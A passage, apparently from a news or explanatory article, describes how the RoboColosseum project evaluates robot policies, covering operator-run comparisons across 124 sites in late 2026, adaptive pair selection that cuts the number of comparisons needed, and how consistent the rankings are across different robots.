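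For RoboColosseum, Nguyen and colleagues employ up to 30 full-time operators instead of relying on volunteers. The operators reset the scenes and judge the attempts in places such as homes, offices, food courts and factories. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, they ran 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, along with the fine-tuning tests. The comparisons amounted to about 280 attempts a day, a third of what a single AutoEval station managed on its drawer. But each comparison used a new task, and a fixed station cannot supply evidence about varied conditions.

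RoboColosseum also saves trials by choosing which policies to compare. After an initial round, its software favours pairs whose relative strength is most uncertain. The ranking from about 400 to 500 comparisons chosen this way agreed with 90% of the final order. Random selection needed roughly 1,000 comparisons to reach 90% agreement and about 4,755 to reach 95%.

Robots vary widely around these averages. When Nguyen and colleagues split the sites into two random halves and ranked the policies separately in each, the two rankings agreed on about 85% of policy pairs for the Franka and the two-armed robot. For the SO-101 they agreed on only 59%, where chance would give 50%.
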